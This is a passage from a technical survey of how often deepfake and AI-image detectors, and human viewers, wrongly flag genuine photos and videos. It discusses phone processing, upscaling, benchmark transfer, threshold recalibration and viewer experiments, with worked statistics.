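*LAION-Mobile* (von Stryk and Keuper, 2026), a much larger test involving one of the same researchers, ran 12 image detectors on 9,115 real phone photos. With thresholds set on a mixture of photos and modern AI images, individual detectors flagged between 17% and 91% of the phone photos as AI-generated. They could hardly tell modern AI images from photos (the best had an AUC of 0.62), so the comparison between phones is more informative than the rates themselves.

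Phones with heavier neural processing did not generally produce more false positives. Of the 12 detectors, two flagged more photos from these phones, six showed no clear difference, and four flagged significantly fewer. The rate was 49 percentage points lower for Tiny-LaDeDa and 39 lower for AIDE. Von Stryk and Keuper suggest that newer phones remove noise that these detectors treat as a sign of generation. This fits another AIDE result, a false positive rate about 25 points higher in very low light, where photos are noisiest. For ten of the 12 detectors, light made a difference of less than 8 points.

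So noise reduction may prevent some false positives, at least in photos from phones released between 2018 and 2020. The collection can't show whether this holds for current phones, which process pictures much more heavily, because only 212 of the roughly 676,000 photos with a known phone release date came from phones released in 2021 or later.

### Upscaling, neural codecs and YouTube

*TGIF2* (2026), a benchmark of AI-edited images, tested detectors on pictures that a generative upscaler had doubled in size. LGrad's AUC fell from 0.85 to 0.49 and GramNet's from 0.76 to 0.50, while UnivFD's hardly changed. This is evidence that upscaling can make detectors worse at telling real images from fake ones, but AUCs alone don't show whether it raises false positives.

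JPEG AI is a new standard that compresses still images with neural networks. *Is JPEG AI going to change image forensics?* (2024) found that detectors tend to label images compressed this way as synthetic, whereas ordinary JPEG compression has roughly the opposite effect. Its preliminary results suggested that training on such images might help, but *Three Forensic Cues for JPEG AI Images* (2025) reports that retraining does not drastically reduce the false positives. This problem doesn't yet affect most video, because H.264 and HEVC are not neural codecs, but it could if platforms adopt a neural video codec.

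Platforms already use machine learning to enhance video. In August 2025, YouTube's Rene Ritchie said the company was running an experiment on some Shorts, its short vertical videos, to "unblur, denoise, and improve clarity in videos during processing". Creators had been complaining since June, according to PPC Land's *YouTube secretly uses AI to enhance videos without creator consent*. Creases in clothes looked sharper, skin looked smoother or more textured and ears sometimes warped, according to PetaPixel's *YouTube is Secretly Editing Users’ Videos Without Their Consent* (2025). One YouTuber, Rhett Shull, showed that the same clip looked different on Instagram.

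YouTube has since announced automatic AI upscaling for uploads below 1080p. In *5 new features to help creators shine on TV screens*, it promises to keep the original files, let creators opt out and label the upscaled version in the settings. If YouTube enlarges a 640 × 360 clip to 1,920 × 1,080, software computes eight of every nine pixels. A detector run on a saved copy of that version analyzes the upscaler's output as much as the camera's.

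Nobody seems to have published detector scores for the same clip before and after YouTube's processing, so its effect on false positives is unknown. The processing has already contributed to one false accusation, when viewers accused Will Smith of inventing concert crowds with AI. Willison (2025) notes that the crowds appear to have been real, but that Smith's team had animated still photos with AI, and YouTube's processing made the result look stranger.

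### When enhanced footage stops being genuine

Digital Camera World's *YouTube admits to applying AI processing* reports that YouTube compared its processing to what a modern phone does. That defence holds only to the extent that phone video is itself a faithful record of the scene. Counting the pixels that software computed can't determine this, because demosaicing already fills in two of the three colours at every pixel, and nearly all colour video shot on phones would therefore count as fake.

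Von Stryk and Keuper call an image real if a camera captured a physical scene, however much the phone processed it, and fake only if a generative model created its content. By this definition, a detector that flags a night-mode photo as fake produces a false positive.

Some phones add content to the photos they take. Samsung phones appear to add texture to the moon when they detect it in a photo, and *What constitutes a Deep Fake?* (2024) uses this example to show how hard it is to separate processing from manipulation under the EU's AI Act. *Addressing Image Authenticity When Cameras Use Generative AI* (2026) warns that the generative software in digital zoom and night modes can add content that was not in the scene, and that people would trust the result because it came straight from a camera. It proposes recovering the image as it was before the generative step, which an examiner could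 then compare with the final image.

Keuper and Keuper would go further and ask whether someone altered an image with harmful intent. They acknowledge that intent is hard to infer from pixels, and they don't list acceptable enhancements. A more workable test may be whether the processing changed anything that matters to the claim someone is making. A warped ear doesn't matter to a claim that a bridge collapsed, but it could matter a good deal to a claim about who was standing on the bridge.

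The choice of definition changes the number of false positives. Counting the 15 lightly edited war photos in NewsGuard's audit as genuine, alongside the 15 originals, gives the right-hand column below, calculated from the results that Blachez and colleagues published:

| Tool | False positives if light edits count as fake | False positives if light edits count as genuine |
|---|---|---|
| ScamAI | 6 of 15 (40%) | 20 of 30 (67%) |
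| ZeroGPT | 3 of 15 (20%) | 15 of 30 (50%) |
| AI or Not | 1 of 15 (7%) | 14 of 30 (47%) |
| Hive | 0 of 15 | 4 of 30 (13%) |
| Sightengine | 0 of 15 | 4 of 30 (13%) |

AI or Not's error count rises from one to fourteen even though its verdicts stay the same. The right-hand column probably overstates the errors a phone's own processing would cause, because NewsGuard made the edits with ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, which can redraw far more of a picture than a noise filter does.

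Whether Hive's flag on Netanyahu's café video was a false positive depends on the same choice. If somebody used an AI filter to blur the background, the flag was correct for a tool meant to detect any use of AI, but a false positive for one meant to detect invented events.

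## Whether benchmark scores carry over, and what recalibration fixes

Developers usually measure a detector's error rates on a public benchmark, but its false positive rate can be many times higher on video from other sources. Recalibrating the threshold on genuine clips from the new source brings the rate back down but doesn't make the detector better at telling fakes from genuine video, so some detectors catch few fakes after recalibration.

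### The first large benchmarks

The detectors of 2019 and 2020 are obsolete, but their results already showed the problem. *FaceForensics++* (2019) describes a collection of face-swapped and re-enacted videos and a hidden test to go with it. For the test, the researchers collected 700 more videos, manipulated some of them, and resized and compressed all of them several times at undisclosed settings. They then picked one difficult frame from each video by hand. Other teams could submit a detector every two weeks but never saw the answers.

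An early version of the paper gives results for six detectors. The scores imply that about half of the 700 images were genuine, which makes it possible to work out the share of fakes each detector caught:

| Detector | Accuracy on the public test set, light compression | Genuine images flagged, hidden test | Fakes caught, hidden test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cozzolino et al. | 80% | 67% | 84% |
| Bayar and Stamm | 90% | 39% | 75% |
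| XceptionNet, whole frame | 81% | 30% | 74% |
| Rahmouni et al. | 84% | 29% | 51% |
| XceptionNet, face only | 98% | 20% | 77% |
| MesoNet | 86% | 18% | 59% |

XceptionNet correctly classified 98% of lightly compressed images and 85% of heavily compressed ones in the public test set. On the hidden test, it flagged one genuine image in five as fake. According to the paper, the detectors lost the most accuracy on genuine images. The researchers chose difficult frames, so the error rates are probably higher than on typical ones.

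Other teams later did far better. The leading entry on the FaceForensics Benchmark, the public ranking for the hidden test, wrongly flags 0.8% of the genuine images. But scores on this test depend heavily on a detector's training data. An XceptionNet trained on ForgeryNet, a collection of more than 200,000 clips, was submitted in August 2021 and flagged 37% of the genuine images, according to FaceForensics Benchmark's *Results for Xception_ForgeryNet* (2021).

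For years, researchers trained detectors on FaceForensics++ and ranked them by their scores on other face-swap collections. Yan, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *DF40*, doubt that the top-ranked detectors could handle deepfakes in circulation, because the collections contain few manipulation methods, many of them out of date.

Facebook ran a much larger contest, the DeepFake Detection Challenge, which ended in 2020. Dolhansky, Bitton and colleagues (2020) report in *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset* that the company hired 3,426 actors and made more than 100,000 face-swapped clips from their recordings. It tested the entries on a public set of 4,000 videos and a private set of 10,000, which included deepfakes from the internet. No one in the test sets appeared in the training set. Facebook reported a best accuracy of about 83% on the public set and 65% on the private one. Dolhansky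 and colleagues still thought a detector trained only on their collection could help an analyst examine a suspicious video.

The contest's organisers also thought about what a false positive costs when fakes are rare. *The Deepfake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Preview Dataset* (2019) proposes a weighted precision, a rough estimate of the precision that a detector would have on ordinary uploads:

$$\text{weighted precision} = \frac{\text{true positives}}{\text{true positives} + \alpha \times \text{false positives}}$$

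Here α is how many times higher the ratio of genuine to fake videos is on a platform than in the test set. The preview sets α to 100. Suppose a test set has 1,000 fakes and 1,000 genuine clips, and a detector catches 900 of the fakes and flags 50 of the genuine clips. Its ordinary precision is 900 out of 950, or 95%. Weighted precision counts each flagged genuine clip 100 times, so it is 900 out of 5,900, or 15%.

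The measure needs many genuine test clips. The preview collection had so few that each false positive changed the result a great deal, which is partly why the organisers chose a weight of 100.

### Video that people already doubted

The genuine clips in the Facebook contest showed paid actors talking. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* uses videos that circulated in 2024 and that somebody suspected of being fake. People submitted most of them to TrueMedia.org for checking, and others came from posts on X whose Community Notes, which are corrections written by users, raised the possibility of manipulation. The collection has 1,072 genuine and 964 fake videos, totalling about 45 hours. The videos and the collection's audio recordings together cover 52 languages. A team of seven labelled the videos by finding the original source where they could and looking for visible signs of AI.

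The team ran three open-source face detectors as released. They then trained each one further on 60% of the collection, which is called fine-tuning, and tested it on the remaining 40%. They also tested six commercial video detectors in the versions available in December 2024, without saying which result belonged to which company. The rates come from the benchmark's supplement, except those for the commercial detector:

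| Detector | AUC on its original test data | AUC on the 2024 videos | Genuine flagged | Fakes caught | Genuine flagged after fine-tuning | Fakes caught after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenConViT | 0.96 | 0.63 | 31% | 50% | 17% | 65% |
| FTCN | 0.87 | 0.50 | 33% | 34% | 30% | 61% |
| Styleflow | 0.95 | 0.51 | 39% | 43% | 61% | 66% |
| Best commercial detector | not given | 0.79 | about 21% | 77% | not tested | not tested |

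As released, FTCN and Styleflow performed close to chance, flagging genuine videos almost as often as fakes. Fine-tuning halved GenConViT's false positive rate and raised its AUC to 0.82. With fine-tuning, FTCN improved mainly by detecting more fakes, while Styleflow's false positive rate rose from 39% to 61% and its AUC barely changed.

*Deepfake-Eval-2024* gives no false positive rate for the commercial detector, but its precision and the share of fakes it caught are both 77%. The detector therefore caught about 742 fakes and wrongly flagged about 222 genuine videos, a false positive rate of 21%, which is consistent with its published accuracy of 78%. At these rates, if 1% of videos were fake, fewer than 4% of the videos it flagged would be fake. A year later, the Purdue test of commercial tools found false positive rates from 6% to 59%.

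The benchmark's best-known result is a 50% average drop in AUC for open-source video detectors, but the published AUCs imply about 41%. The 50% figure fits if GenConViT's AUC was once recorded as 0.37, which is what 0.63 becomes if the scores are read in reverse. The team probably corrected the table but not the summary. The table also has an error in FTCN's row, which lists the detector as catching 67% of the fakes and missing 66%. Its other scores fit a catch rate of 34%.

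These false positive rates could be too high or too low for ordinary video. People tended to submit clips they couldn't judge themselves, so the genuine ones are harder than average. But the team excluded videos with filters or effects, and videos too poor in quality to show clear mouth movements. Those are some of the genuine clips a detector would be most likely to flag.

A detector fine-tuned on such a collection could also gain some accuracy by learning differences in frame size and length, which wouldn't help on a genuine vertical clip. The most common frame size is 1,280 × 720 for the genuine videos and 576 × 720 for the fakes, and the genuine videos last 97 seconds on average, compared with 60 for the fakes. The results don't show whether any of the three detectors learned these differences.

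### Recognising the collection instead of the fake

Cakiroglu and colleagues measured how well that kind of shortcut can work. They trained a simple classifier on the numbers of I-frames, P-frames and B-frames in each clip, which a program can read from the file without decoding any frames. The classifier told genuine clips from generated ones with an AUC of 0.999 on GenVidBench, 0.997 on AIGVDBench, 0.893 on the DVF collection and 0.839 on GenVideo.

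Clip length mostly explains the classifier's score on GenVidBench. The two sets of genuine clips average about 770 and 320 frames, while the generated clips from each model average between 13 and 60. Length alone doesn't explain the score on AIGVDBench. The classifier still scored 0.945 there when limited to the first 12 predicted frames of every clip, because the mix of P-frames and B-frames still differed between genuine and generated clips.

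Re-encoding every clip at one setting and comparing the same number of frames reduced the AUC to chance on GenVidBench but left it at 0.61 to 0.63 on the other three benchmarks. The encoder still sets where B-frames go and where a change of shot needs a new I-frame, and those settings depend on each clip's content. Forcing a fixed pattern of frame types and dropping clips shorter than two seconds brought the AUC to exactly 0.5 on every benchmark.

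A detector that uses only pixels has no access to these counts, but the length, frame rate and compression behind them affect the pixels. Re-encoding cannot remove every such difference without also removing the traces of generation. Cakiroglu and colleagues therefore trained the same type of classifier, on the same features, to tell two collections of genuine video apart. If a detector's features separate two sets of genuine video nearly as well as they separate genuine from fake, its benchmark score may come mostly from differences unrelated to AI generation.

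ReStraV's features did badly on this comparison. With every clip re-encoded at 8 frames a second, they separated genuine from generated clips with an AUC of 0.60, barely above the 0.59 they reached between the two genuine collections in GenVidBench. WaveRep's final scores did well, with an AUC of 0.97 for genuine against generated clips and 0.54 between the two genuine collections. Its internal features reached 0.98 on the first test but also separated the two genuine collections at 0.78, so they contain a good deal of information about where a clip came from.

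Few developers can run this check. Of the four benchmarks, only GenVidBench supplies two genuine collections with a label on each clip. Cakiroglu and colleagues reviewed 20 recent papers on AI-generated video, and none had fully tested whether a detector could tell its genuine sources apart.

### One threshold, six genuine collections

The practical question is what happens when a detector with a threshold from one benchmark meets genuine video from another source. Cakiroglu and colleagues took the classifiers and the 5% thresholds from their re-encoding experiment and scored up to 500 genuine clips from each of six collections. Vript and HD-VG-130M supply GenVidBench's genuine clips, and OpenVid-HD supplies AIGVDBench's. The table gives the percentage of genuine clips flagged:

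| Features | Trained on | Vript | HD-VG-130M | OpenVid-HD | MSR-VTT | Kinetics-400 | DVF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | GenVidBench | 4 | 7 | 17 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| CLIP | AIGVDBench | 5 | 3 | 6 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| WaveRep, final scores | GenVidBench | 5 | 4 | 7 | 7 | 3 | 27 |
| WaveRep, final scores | AIGVDBench | 4 | 3 | 6 | 5 | 2 | 24 |
| WaveRep, internal features | GenVidBench | 4 | 5 | 4 | 81 | 15 | 33 |
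| WaveRep, internal features | AIGVDBench | 10 | 12 | 5 | 100 | 60 | 48 |
| ReStraV | GenVidBench | 4 | 5 | 5 | 28 | 3 | 5 |
| ReStraV | AIGVDBench | 9 | 12 | 5 | 90 | 10 | 12 |

The worst results are on MSR-VTT, a set of captioned YouTube clips. With WaveRep's internal features, the classifier flagged 81% or 100% of the clips, depending on the training benchmark. With ReStraV's, it flagged up to 90%.

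The originals of these clips ran at 25 to 30 frames a second, but the GenVideo benchmark distributes them at 3 frames a second and a size of 298 × 224 pixels. At that rate ReStraV's two-second window holds only about seven different frames, so most of the 24 frames it reads are repeats. The re-encoding experiment had the same problem, but less severely.

Repeated frames explain WaveRep's result less well, because WaveRep scores each frame separately. The small frame size is a more likely cause. When Cakiroglu and colleagues enlarged the frames to 512 × 512 pixels, WaveRep's false positive rate on MSR-VTT fell from 100% to below 50%. They caution that the test can't separate the effects of the clips' content from those of GenVideo's processing.

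The result on Kinetics-400 is more worrying. The dataset consists of H.264 YouTube clips of people doing everyday activities, at 1,280 × 720 pixels and 30 frames a second. The classifier flagged 60% of them as synthetic when it used WaveRep's internal features and was trained on AIGVDBench.

Differences in processing caused many of the false positives but not all of them. The team repeated the test after re-encoding every training and test clip in the same way. A classifier using WaveRep's final scores then flagged at most 9% of any collection. One using WaveRep's internal features, trained on AIGVDBench, still flagged 35% of MSR-VTT and 29% of Kinetics-400, and ReStraV still flagged 43% of MSR-VTT. These rates are for retrained classifiers, and the developers' released detectors might flag different collections.

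A detector can also keep a low false positive rate on a new collection while missing most of its fakes. After training on GenVidBench, ReStraV flagged 5% of AIGVDBench's genuine clips, as intended, but caught only 22% of its fakes, compared with 92% on GenVidBench.

New generators cause that kind of loss even when the genuine clips stay the same. Ma and colleagues trained detectors on the output of one generator, Open-Sora, and tested them on the output of 20 generation set-ups. The video classifier MViTv2 had an AUC of 1.00 on Open-Sora but averaged 0.66. X3D and the image detector NPR also scored 1.00 on Open-Sora, and averaged 0.84 and 0.69 respectively.

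### What recalibration restores

Cakiroglu and colleagues tested whether moving a misplaced threshold helps. They took half of the genuine clips in the new collection (between 231 and 3,000 clips), chose the threshold that flagged 5% of them, and measured the false positive rate on the other half. For the CLIP, ReStraV and WaveRep features, the figures are averages over moving from GenVidBench to AIGVDBench and back. The last row is for a classifier that reads only the motion vectors in the file. They moved this classifier between all four benchmarks.

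| Features | Genuine flagged, old threshold | Genuine flagged, new threshold | Fakes caught, old threshold | Fakes caught, new threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WaveRep, internal features | 8% | about 5% | 99% | 99% |
| WaveRep, final scores | 5% | about 5% | 95% | 93% |
| CLIP | 9% | about 5% | 40% | 35% |
| ReStraV | 9% | about 5% | 39% | 22% |
| Motion vectors | 18% | about 5% | 23% | 9% |

The false positive rate necessarily returned to about 5% in every case, because both halves came from the same collection. The experiment therefore measures how many more fakes are missed after recalibration. WaveRep's features missed almost no additional fakes, but the share of fakes ReStraV caught fell from 39% to 22%.

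Recalibration changes how many clips a detector flags but not how it ranks them. ReStraV's likelihood ratio, its true positive rate divided by its false positive rate, was 39/9 (about 4.3) before recalibration and 22/5 (about 4.4) afterwards. If 1% of clips are fake, about 4% of its flags are correct in either case. Recalibration therefore reduces the number of wrong accusations, but each flag is about as likely to be wrong as before.

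The engineers' claim that a bad threshold can make a good detector look bad therefore holds for WaveRep on these benchmarks but not for ReStraV. However, two of the five generators whose fakes WaveRep had to catch in AIGVDBench were also among the four it was trained on, and the clips had not been repeatedly reposted. On the reposted clips in the Liu benchmark, WaveRep caught only 14% of the fakes, even with a threshold set on the benchmark's own genuine clips.

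Cakiroglu and colleagues also tried to correct the features themselves. They removed the information that separated the training benchmark's genuine clips from those in the new collection, then retrained the classifier on the rest. The average AUC was 0.797, compared with 0.801 without the correction.

### Who has enough genuine video to recalibrate

Recalibration also takes a fair number of genuine clips. If someone sets a threshold on *n* clips to reach a target rate *f*, the rate they actually get varies around the target with a standard deviation of roughly

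$$\sqrt{\frac{f(1-f)}{n}}$$

To land within half the target rate on either side, 19 times out of 20, they need about this many clips:

| Target false positive rate | Acceptable range | Genuine clips needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.5% to 7.5% | 300 |
| 1% | 0.5% to 1.5% | 1,600 |
| 0.1% | 0.05% to 0.15% | 16,000 |

The clips used to set the threshold must be separate recordings, since ten excerpts from one video provide little more information than one. When Cakiroglu and colleagues aimed for a 5% false positive rate, individual results ranged from 2.1% to 12.1%, and the spread was widest where they had only 231 clips to set the threshold.

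A large platform can sample far more uploads than that, although it can't verify that each one is genuine. A few fakes in the sample do limited harm. Suppose 100 of 10,000 sampled uploads are fake and the platform sets the threshold to flag the top 1%. If the detector ranks all the fakes highest, they make up that 1%, and the threshold ends up above every genuine clip in the sample. The platform then gets fewer false positives than it aimed for but misses more of the fakes that score slightly lower.

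A bigger problem for a platform is that an overall false positive rate can hide much higher rates on some kinds of video. Cakiroglu and colleagues set one threshold for their motion-vector classifier on a mixture of MSR-VTT and Kinetics-400 clips. It flagged 0.4% of the MSR-VTT clips and 9% of the Kinetics-400 clips, which average to about the intended 5%. A platform that calibrates on all its uploads together could likewise reach 1% overall while flagging a much larger share of dashcam footage, or of clips from one model of phone. It would have to set, or at least check, the threshold on a separate sample of each kind of video.

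A newsroom has plenty of verified footage in its archive, but much of it is clean material from professional cameras, while the clips it needs to check arrive through WhatsApp or TikTok. The dependence on processing in the tests above suggests that a threshold set on the archive would probably be wrong for those clips. An examiner with a single file of unknown history can't tell which genuine clips to compare it with.

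Training a classifier to tell the calibration clips from the new ones is a simple way to spot a bad match, and it requires no fakes. If the classifier succeeds easily, the old threshold is suspect. For the motion-vector classifier, every false positive rate that moved more than ten points from its 5% target occurred where such a classifier could separate the two genuine sets with an AUC of at least 0.80. Easy separation doesn't always mean the threshold has failed, since in two other cases the AUC was 0.96 or more and the false positive rate stayed within two points of its target.

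### Training on emulated platform compression

If genuine clips that have been through a platform are hard to collect, one can try to simulate them. Montibeller and colleagues built their emulator, which estimates a platform's compression settings from a few uploads, to produce training video. They tested it with four standard image-recognition networks and five kinds of face manipulation from FaceForensics++. They first trained the networks on videos that had not been shared on any platform, then fine-tuned them on copies of 280 videos, half of them genuine. These copies were either downloaded from Facebook or YouTube or made with the emulator.

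On videos shared through Facebook, fine-tuning on emulated copies helped about as much as fine-tuning on copies that had actually been shared, and both improved only the detection of fakes. The networks passed about the same share of genuine clips with or without fine-tuning, as one would expect if a single platform encode mostly erases the traces of manipulation. The genuine clips may also have lost little more to Facebook's compression. As Dolhansky and colleagues point out, FaceForensics++ took its videos from YouTube, so the "unshared" copies had already been through one platform's encoder.

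The result on YouTube differed for one manipulation method, NeuralTextures. Networks tuned on emulated copies caught fewer of these fakes than networks tuned on real downloads, but they also flagged fewer genuine videos as fake. A shift of all the scores toward "genuine" would produce this pattern. Montibeller and colleagues suspect that their fixed threshold of 0.5 caused the difference, and recalibration would test this.

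The first experiments used copies that an earlier team had shared in 2021, so Montibeller and colleagues repeated them in 2025 with new uploads to Facebook, YouTube and Bluesky. The emulator worked consistently for Bluesky, where they could upload all 140 videos in each class. Results were less consistent for the other two platforms, where upload limits allowed only 50, leaving at most 26 videos for estimating the settings at each resolution. When they resampled the older uploads, the estimates stabilized at about 30 videos per resolution.

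That drawback is small, and the emulator may have another use. A newsroom could run its verified archive through it and set a detector's threshold on the output, which would look much more like the clips its readers send in. But the copies would vary less than real ones, because the emulator applies one average quality setting to all videos of a given output size, while platforms adjust compression to the content. It also imitates one upload rather than a chain of reposts. The sample would therefore lack genuine clips that a platform had compressed unusually hard, and the true false positive rate could be higher than the newsroom intended. Montibeller and colleagues didn't try recalibrating, so their experiments don't show how large the gap would be.

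## How often human viewers and analysts doubt genuine video

Like detectors, viewers have a threshold for calling a clip fake, and a warning or a news story can shift it. In experiments since 2021, ordinary viewers have called between a fifth and more than a third of genuine clips fake. Analysts who can trace a clip's source probably do much better, but no blind test has shown them reaching the 90% accuracy that one benchmark suggests.

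### Skill and suspicion

Accuracy mixes together two things that psychologists measure separately. Sensitivity is how well a viewer can tell real from fake. Response bias is a habit of favouring one answer. Both come from the true and false positive rates, where *z* turns a rate into a position on a bell curve:

$$d' = z(\text{TPR}) - z(\text{FPR}) \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(\text{TPR}) + z(\text{FPR})]$$

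A sensitivity (*d′*) of 0 means the viewer is guessing. A positive bias (*c*) means the viewer leans towards "real", and a negative bias means the viewer leans towards "fake".

Suppose three viewers have the same sensitivity, 0.66, and each watches 100 genuine clips and 100 fakes:

| Viewer | Bias | Genuine clips called fake | Fakes caught | Right answers out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | +0.5 | 20 | 43 | 123 |
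| Neutral | 0 | 37 | 63 | 126 |
| Suspicious | −0.5 | 57 | 80 | 123 |

The suspicious viewer catches 37 more fakes than the trusting one but also mistakes 37 more genuine clips for fakes. The suspicious viewer therefore has nearly three times as many false positives and is no better at telling genuine clips from fake ones.

An accuracy figure gives little information about how often people doubt genuine video, because a viewer who guesses can have any false positive rate from 0% to 100%. *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 56 papers, and its preprint was titled *As good as chance*. The largest single experiment has the same limitation. *Deepfake detection by human crowds, machines, and machine-informed crowds* (Groh and colleagues, 2022) tested 15,016 people and found them about as accurate as the leading detector of the time, though the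 two made different mistakes. *Diverse Misinformation* (2022) gives the viewers' accuracy as 66%. If half the videos were fake, the false positive rate and the miss rate must add up to 68%, so viewers with no bias would have flagged about 34% of the genuine videos.

### Rates in the main experiments

Köbis, Doležalová and Soraperra (2021), in *Fooled twice*, showed 210 people 16 short clips of unknown actors from Facebook's deepfake contest. Every clip had a genuine and a face-swapped version, and each person saw one of them. The participants knew that half the clips were fake but still answered "authentic" 67.4% of the time, and they were right 57.6% of the time. If *x* is the percentage of genuine clips they called authentic and *y* the percentage of fakes, then

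$$\frac{x+y}{2} = 67.4 \qquad \frac{x+(100-y)}{2} = 57.6$$

which gives *x* = 75 and *y* = 60. Viewers flagged 25% of the genuine clips and caught 40% of the fakes. The rate for individual genuine clips ran from 13% to 41%, and 14 people called every clip authentic.

Later experiments used generated scenes as well as swapped faces. In *Sure Enough to Share?*, Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested 973 US adults on silent clips of everyday health, nature and entertainment scenes. Each person saw nine genuine clips and nine made with Sora 2, Veo 3 or Midjourney. Participants called 36.5% of the genuine clips AI-generated and correctly identified 61.5% of the fakes. Their sensitivity was 0.66 and their bias was close to zero. In 2021, sensitivity was 0.48 and bias was 0.52 towards "authentic".

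Growing suspicion could explain this change in bias, but so could differences between the studies. Köbis and colleagues showed face swaps to a mostly British group, while Xue and colleagues showed whole generated scenes to Americans.

In *Synthetic Realities* (Sarfraz, Karim and Kim, 2025), 87 participants judged 36 clips, half of them genuine, and flagged 36% of the genuine ones as AI. They caught only 57% of the fakes, so they answered "AI" for about 47% of all clips, a slight lean towards "real". Sarfraz, Karim and Kim nevertheless conclude that viewers are biased towards assuming AI, which fits the landscape clips better, since viewers flagged about 52% of the genuine nature clips. If the three themes had equal numbers of genuine clips, the combined rate for film and historical footage was about 28%.

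*How do people watch AI-generated videos of physical scenes?* (2026) gives what looks like a much lower rate, with 15.5% for real videos misclassified as AI and 18.1% for the reverse. These must be shares of all answers, not of the genuine videos alone, because they add up to 33.6%, exactly the average error rate across the paper's two sets of videos. If half the videos were genuine, viewers flagged about 31% of them as AI.

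The best human results come from Postiglione, Gortner and Subrahmanian (2026), in *Human–AI Ensembles Improve Deepfake Detection in Low-to-Medium Quality Videos*. One group of 100 people judged face manipulations of YouTube videos from the DF40 benchmark. Another group of 100 judged videos that volunteers had filmed at home on their own devices, mixed with face-swapped versions. Average accuracy was 74% on DF40 and 78% on the home videos. The paper also gives F1, a score that combines precision with the share of fakes caught. When half the clips are fake,

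$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{TPR}}{\text{TPR} + \text{FPR} + 1}$$

Together with the accuracy, this implies that viewers flagged roughly 32% of the genuine DF40 clips and 21% of the genuine home videos. These rates are approximate because they come from averages over participants.

| Experiment | Genuine clips called fake | Fakes caught | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Köbis and colleagues | 25% | 40% | 1.6 |
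| Sarfraz and colleagues | 36% | 57% | 1.6 |
| *How do people watch AI-generated videos of physical scenes?* | about 31% | about 64% | 2.1 |
| Xue and colleagues | 37% | 62% | 1.7 |
| Postiglione and colleagues, YouTube faces | about 32% | about 81% | 2.5 |
| Postiglione and colleagues, home videos | about 21% | about 78% | 3.7 |

With likelihood ratios this low, one viewer's opinion is weak evidence. If 1% of clips are fake, a clip that one of these viewers calls fake has a 2% to 4% chance of being fake.

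All these experiments asked people to look for fakes, and most made them choose between two answers, so some false positives came from people who were unsure. *Deepfakes and scientific knowledge dissemination* let people answer "cannot tell", and between 50% and 66% of answers about authentic videos were correct, depending on the group. Some of the remaining answers were "cannot tell" rather than "fake".

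People's confidence is better at showing which of their own answers are likely to be right than at showing which people are accurate. Viewers in experiments by Postiglione and colleagues were clearly more confident when they were right. But in a study by Xue and colleagues, the least accurate quarter of participants were right 45% of the time and reported an average confidence of 62%, while the most accurate quarter were right 82% of the time and reported 67%.

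### Students and specialists on reposted clips

Liu and colleagues asked 212 undergraduates and 13 AI specialists (graduate students and industry researchers) to judge the same 22 clips from the Reality Perception Gap benchmark, 10 of them genuine. The group called about one in three genuine clips fake. Its overall accuracy was 54.7%, almost the same as the 54.5% it would have got by calling every clip fake.

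The published accuracies imply that students flagged about 34% of the genuine clips and specialists about 25%. The specialists flagged fewer because they said "fake" less often overall, not because they were better judges, and they also caught fewer fakes (33%, against 46% for the students). Sensitivity, the ability to tell fake clips from genuine ones, works out at about 0.2 for the specialists and 0.3 for the students, both close to guessing.

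The test used only ten genuine clips, too few to estimate precisely how often viewers doubt genuine video. Replacing a clip that 20% of viewers doubt with one that 80% doubt would raise the overall rate by six percentage points. The benchmark's editing also changed the playback speed of some clips, which may have made genuine footage look odd.

Students flagged the three genuine clips with camera effects about 36% of the time and the other seven 33% of the time, whereas the detector D3's false positive rate rose by 39 points on clips with such effects. People may be used to blurry autofocus and grain, but three clips are too few to establish that.

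### Picture quality, warnings and training

Low quality affects people less consistently than it affects detectors. In tests by Postiglione and colleagues, noise, colour and contrast predicted detectors' accuracy but mostly not people's. People's accuracy depended more on face size, rising on DF40 from about 67% for small faces to 87% for large ones.

Heavy compression can still make people less accurate. Köbis and colleagues cite an earlier test on still images from FaceForensics++, in which people correctly judged 69% of high-quality images and 59% of low-quality ones. These accuracy figures don't show whether poor quality made people doubt genuine faces or trust fake ones.

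Köbis and colleagues had some participants first read a text about the dangers of deepfakes and offered others a £3 bonus for a correct answer, but neither group was significantly more accurate than the control group. The group averages imply false positive rates of 26% for the group that read the text and 24% for both the bonus and control groups. Most participants already said they were highly motivated, which left little room for improvement.

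*Deepfake detection with and without content warnings* concludes that labeling an individual video does not help people look more closely and find the flaws themselves. People who accept a label are therefore trusting whoever applied it, and are unlikely to notice when a genuine video is wrongly labeled.

Telling people to look for fakes seems to improve their accuracy. In *Diverse Misinformation*, people who had not been told to watch for deepfakes were 51% accurate, compared with 66% for the alerted viewers in the experiment by Groh and colleagues. The two tests used different participants and procedures, so the warning may not explain the whole gap.

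The systematic review *Human Performance in Deepfake Detection*, by Somoray, Miller and Holmes, found mixed results from attempts to improve people's performance. The most encouraging result comes from an experiment described by Köbis and colleagues, in which more than 15,000 people judged manipulated still images, learned whether they had been right and tried again. Their accuracy rose to 88%. Examples alone help less, at least for sound. In *Warning*, an experiment on fake speech, hearing examples first raised listeners' AUC only from 0.74 to 0.76. General familiarity with deepfakes did not predict accuracy in the video tests by Postiglione and colleagues.

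Training can also improve accuracy while making false positives more common. If a course raises the share of fakes that viewers catch from 45% to 65% and the share of genuine clips they wrongly flag from 33% to 40%, their accuracy on an even mix of fake and genuine clips rises from 56% to 62.5%.

### What a detector's score does to viewers

Groh and colleagues also tested how seeing a detector's answer affects people's judgments. Participants watched a video and used a slider to show how certain they were that it was genuine or a deepfake. They then saw the probability given by the model that won Facebook's contest and could change their answer. *Diverse Misinformation* gives their accuracy as 66% before seeing the model's answer and 73% after. But when the model was wrong, seeing its score often made people less accurate.

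*Beyond AI advice* (2026), which reanalyses the data, gives the model's accuracy on the 54 videos as 78%, or about 12 errors. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) gives the model's AUC as 0.95. If the scores for genuine and fake videos followed bell curves of equal width, a detector with that AUC could reach about 88% accuracy, with six or seven errors. Some of the bad advice probably came from a badly placed threshold, which recalibration might have fixed.

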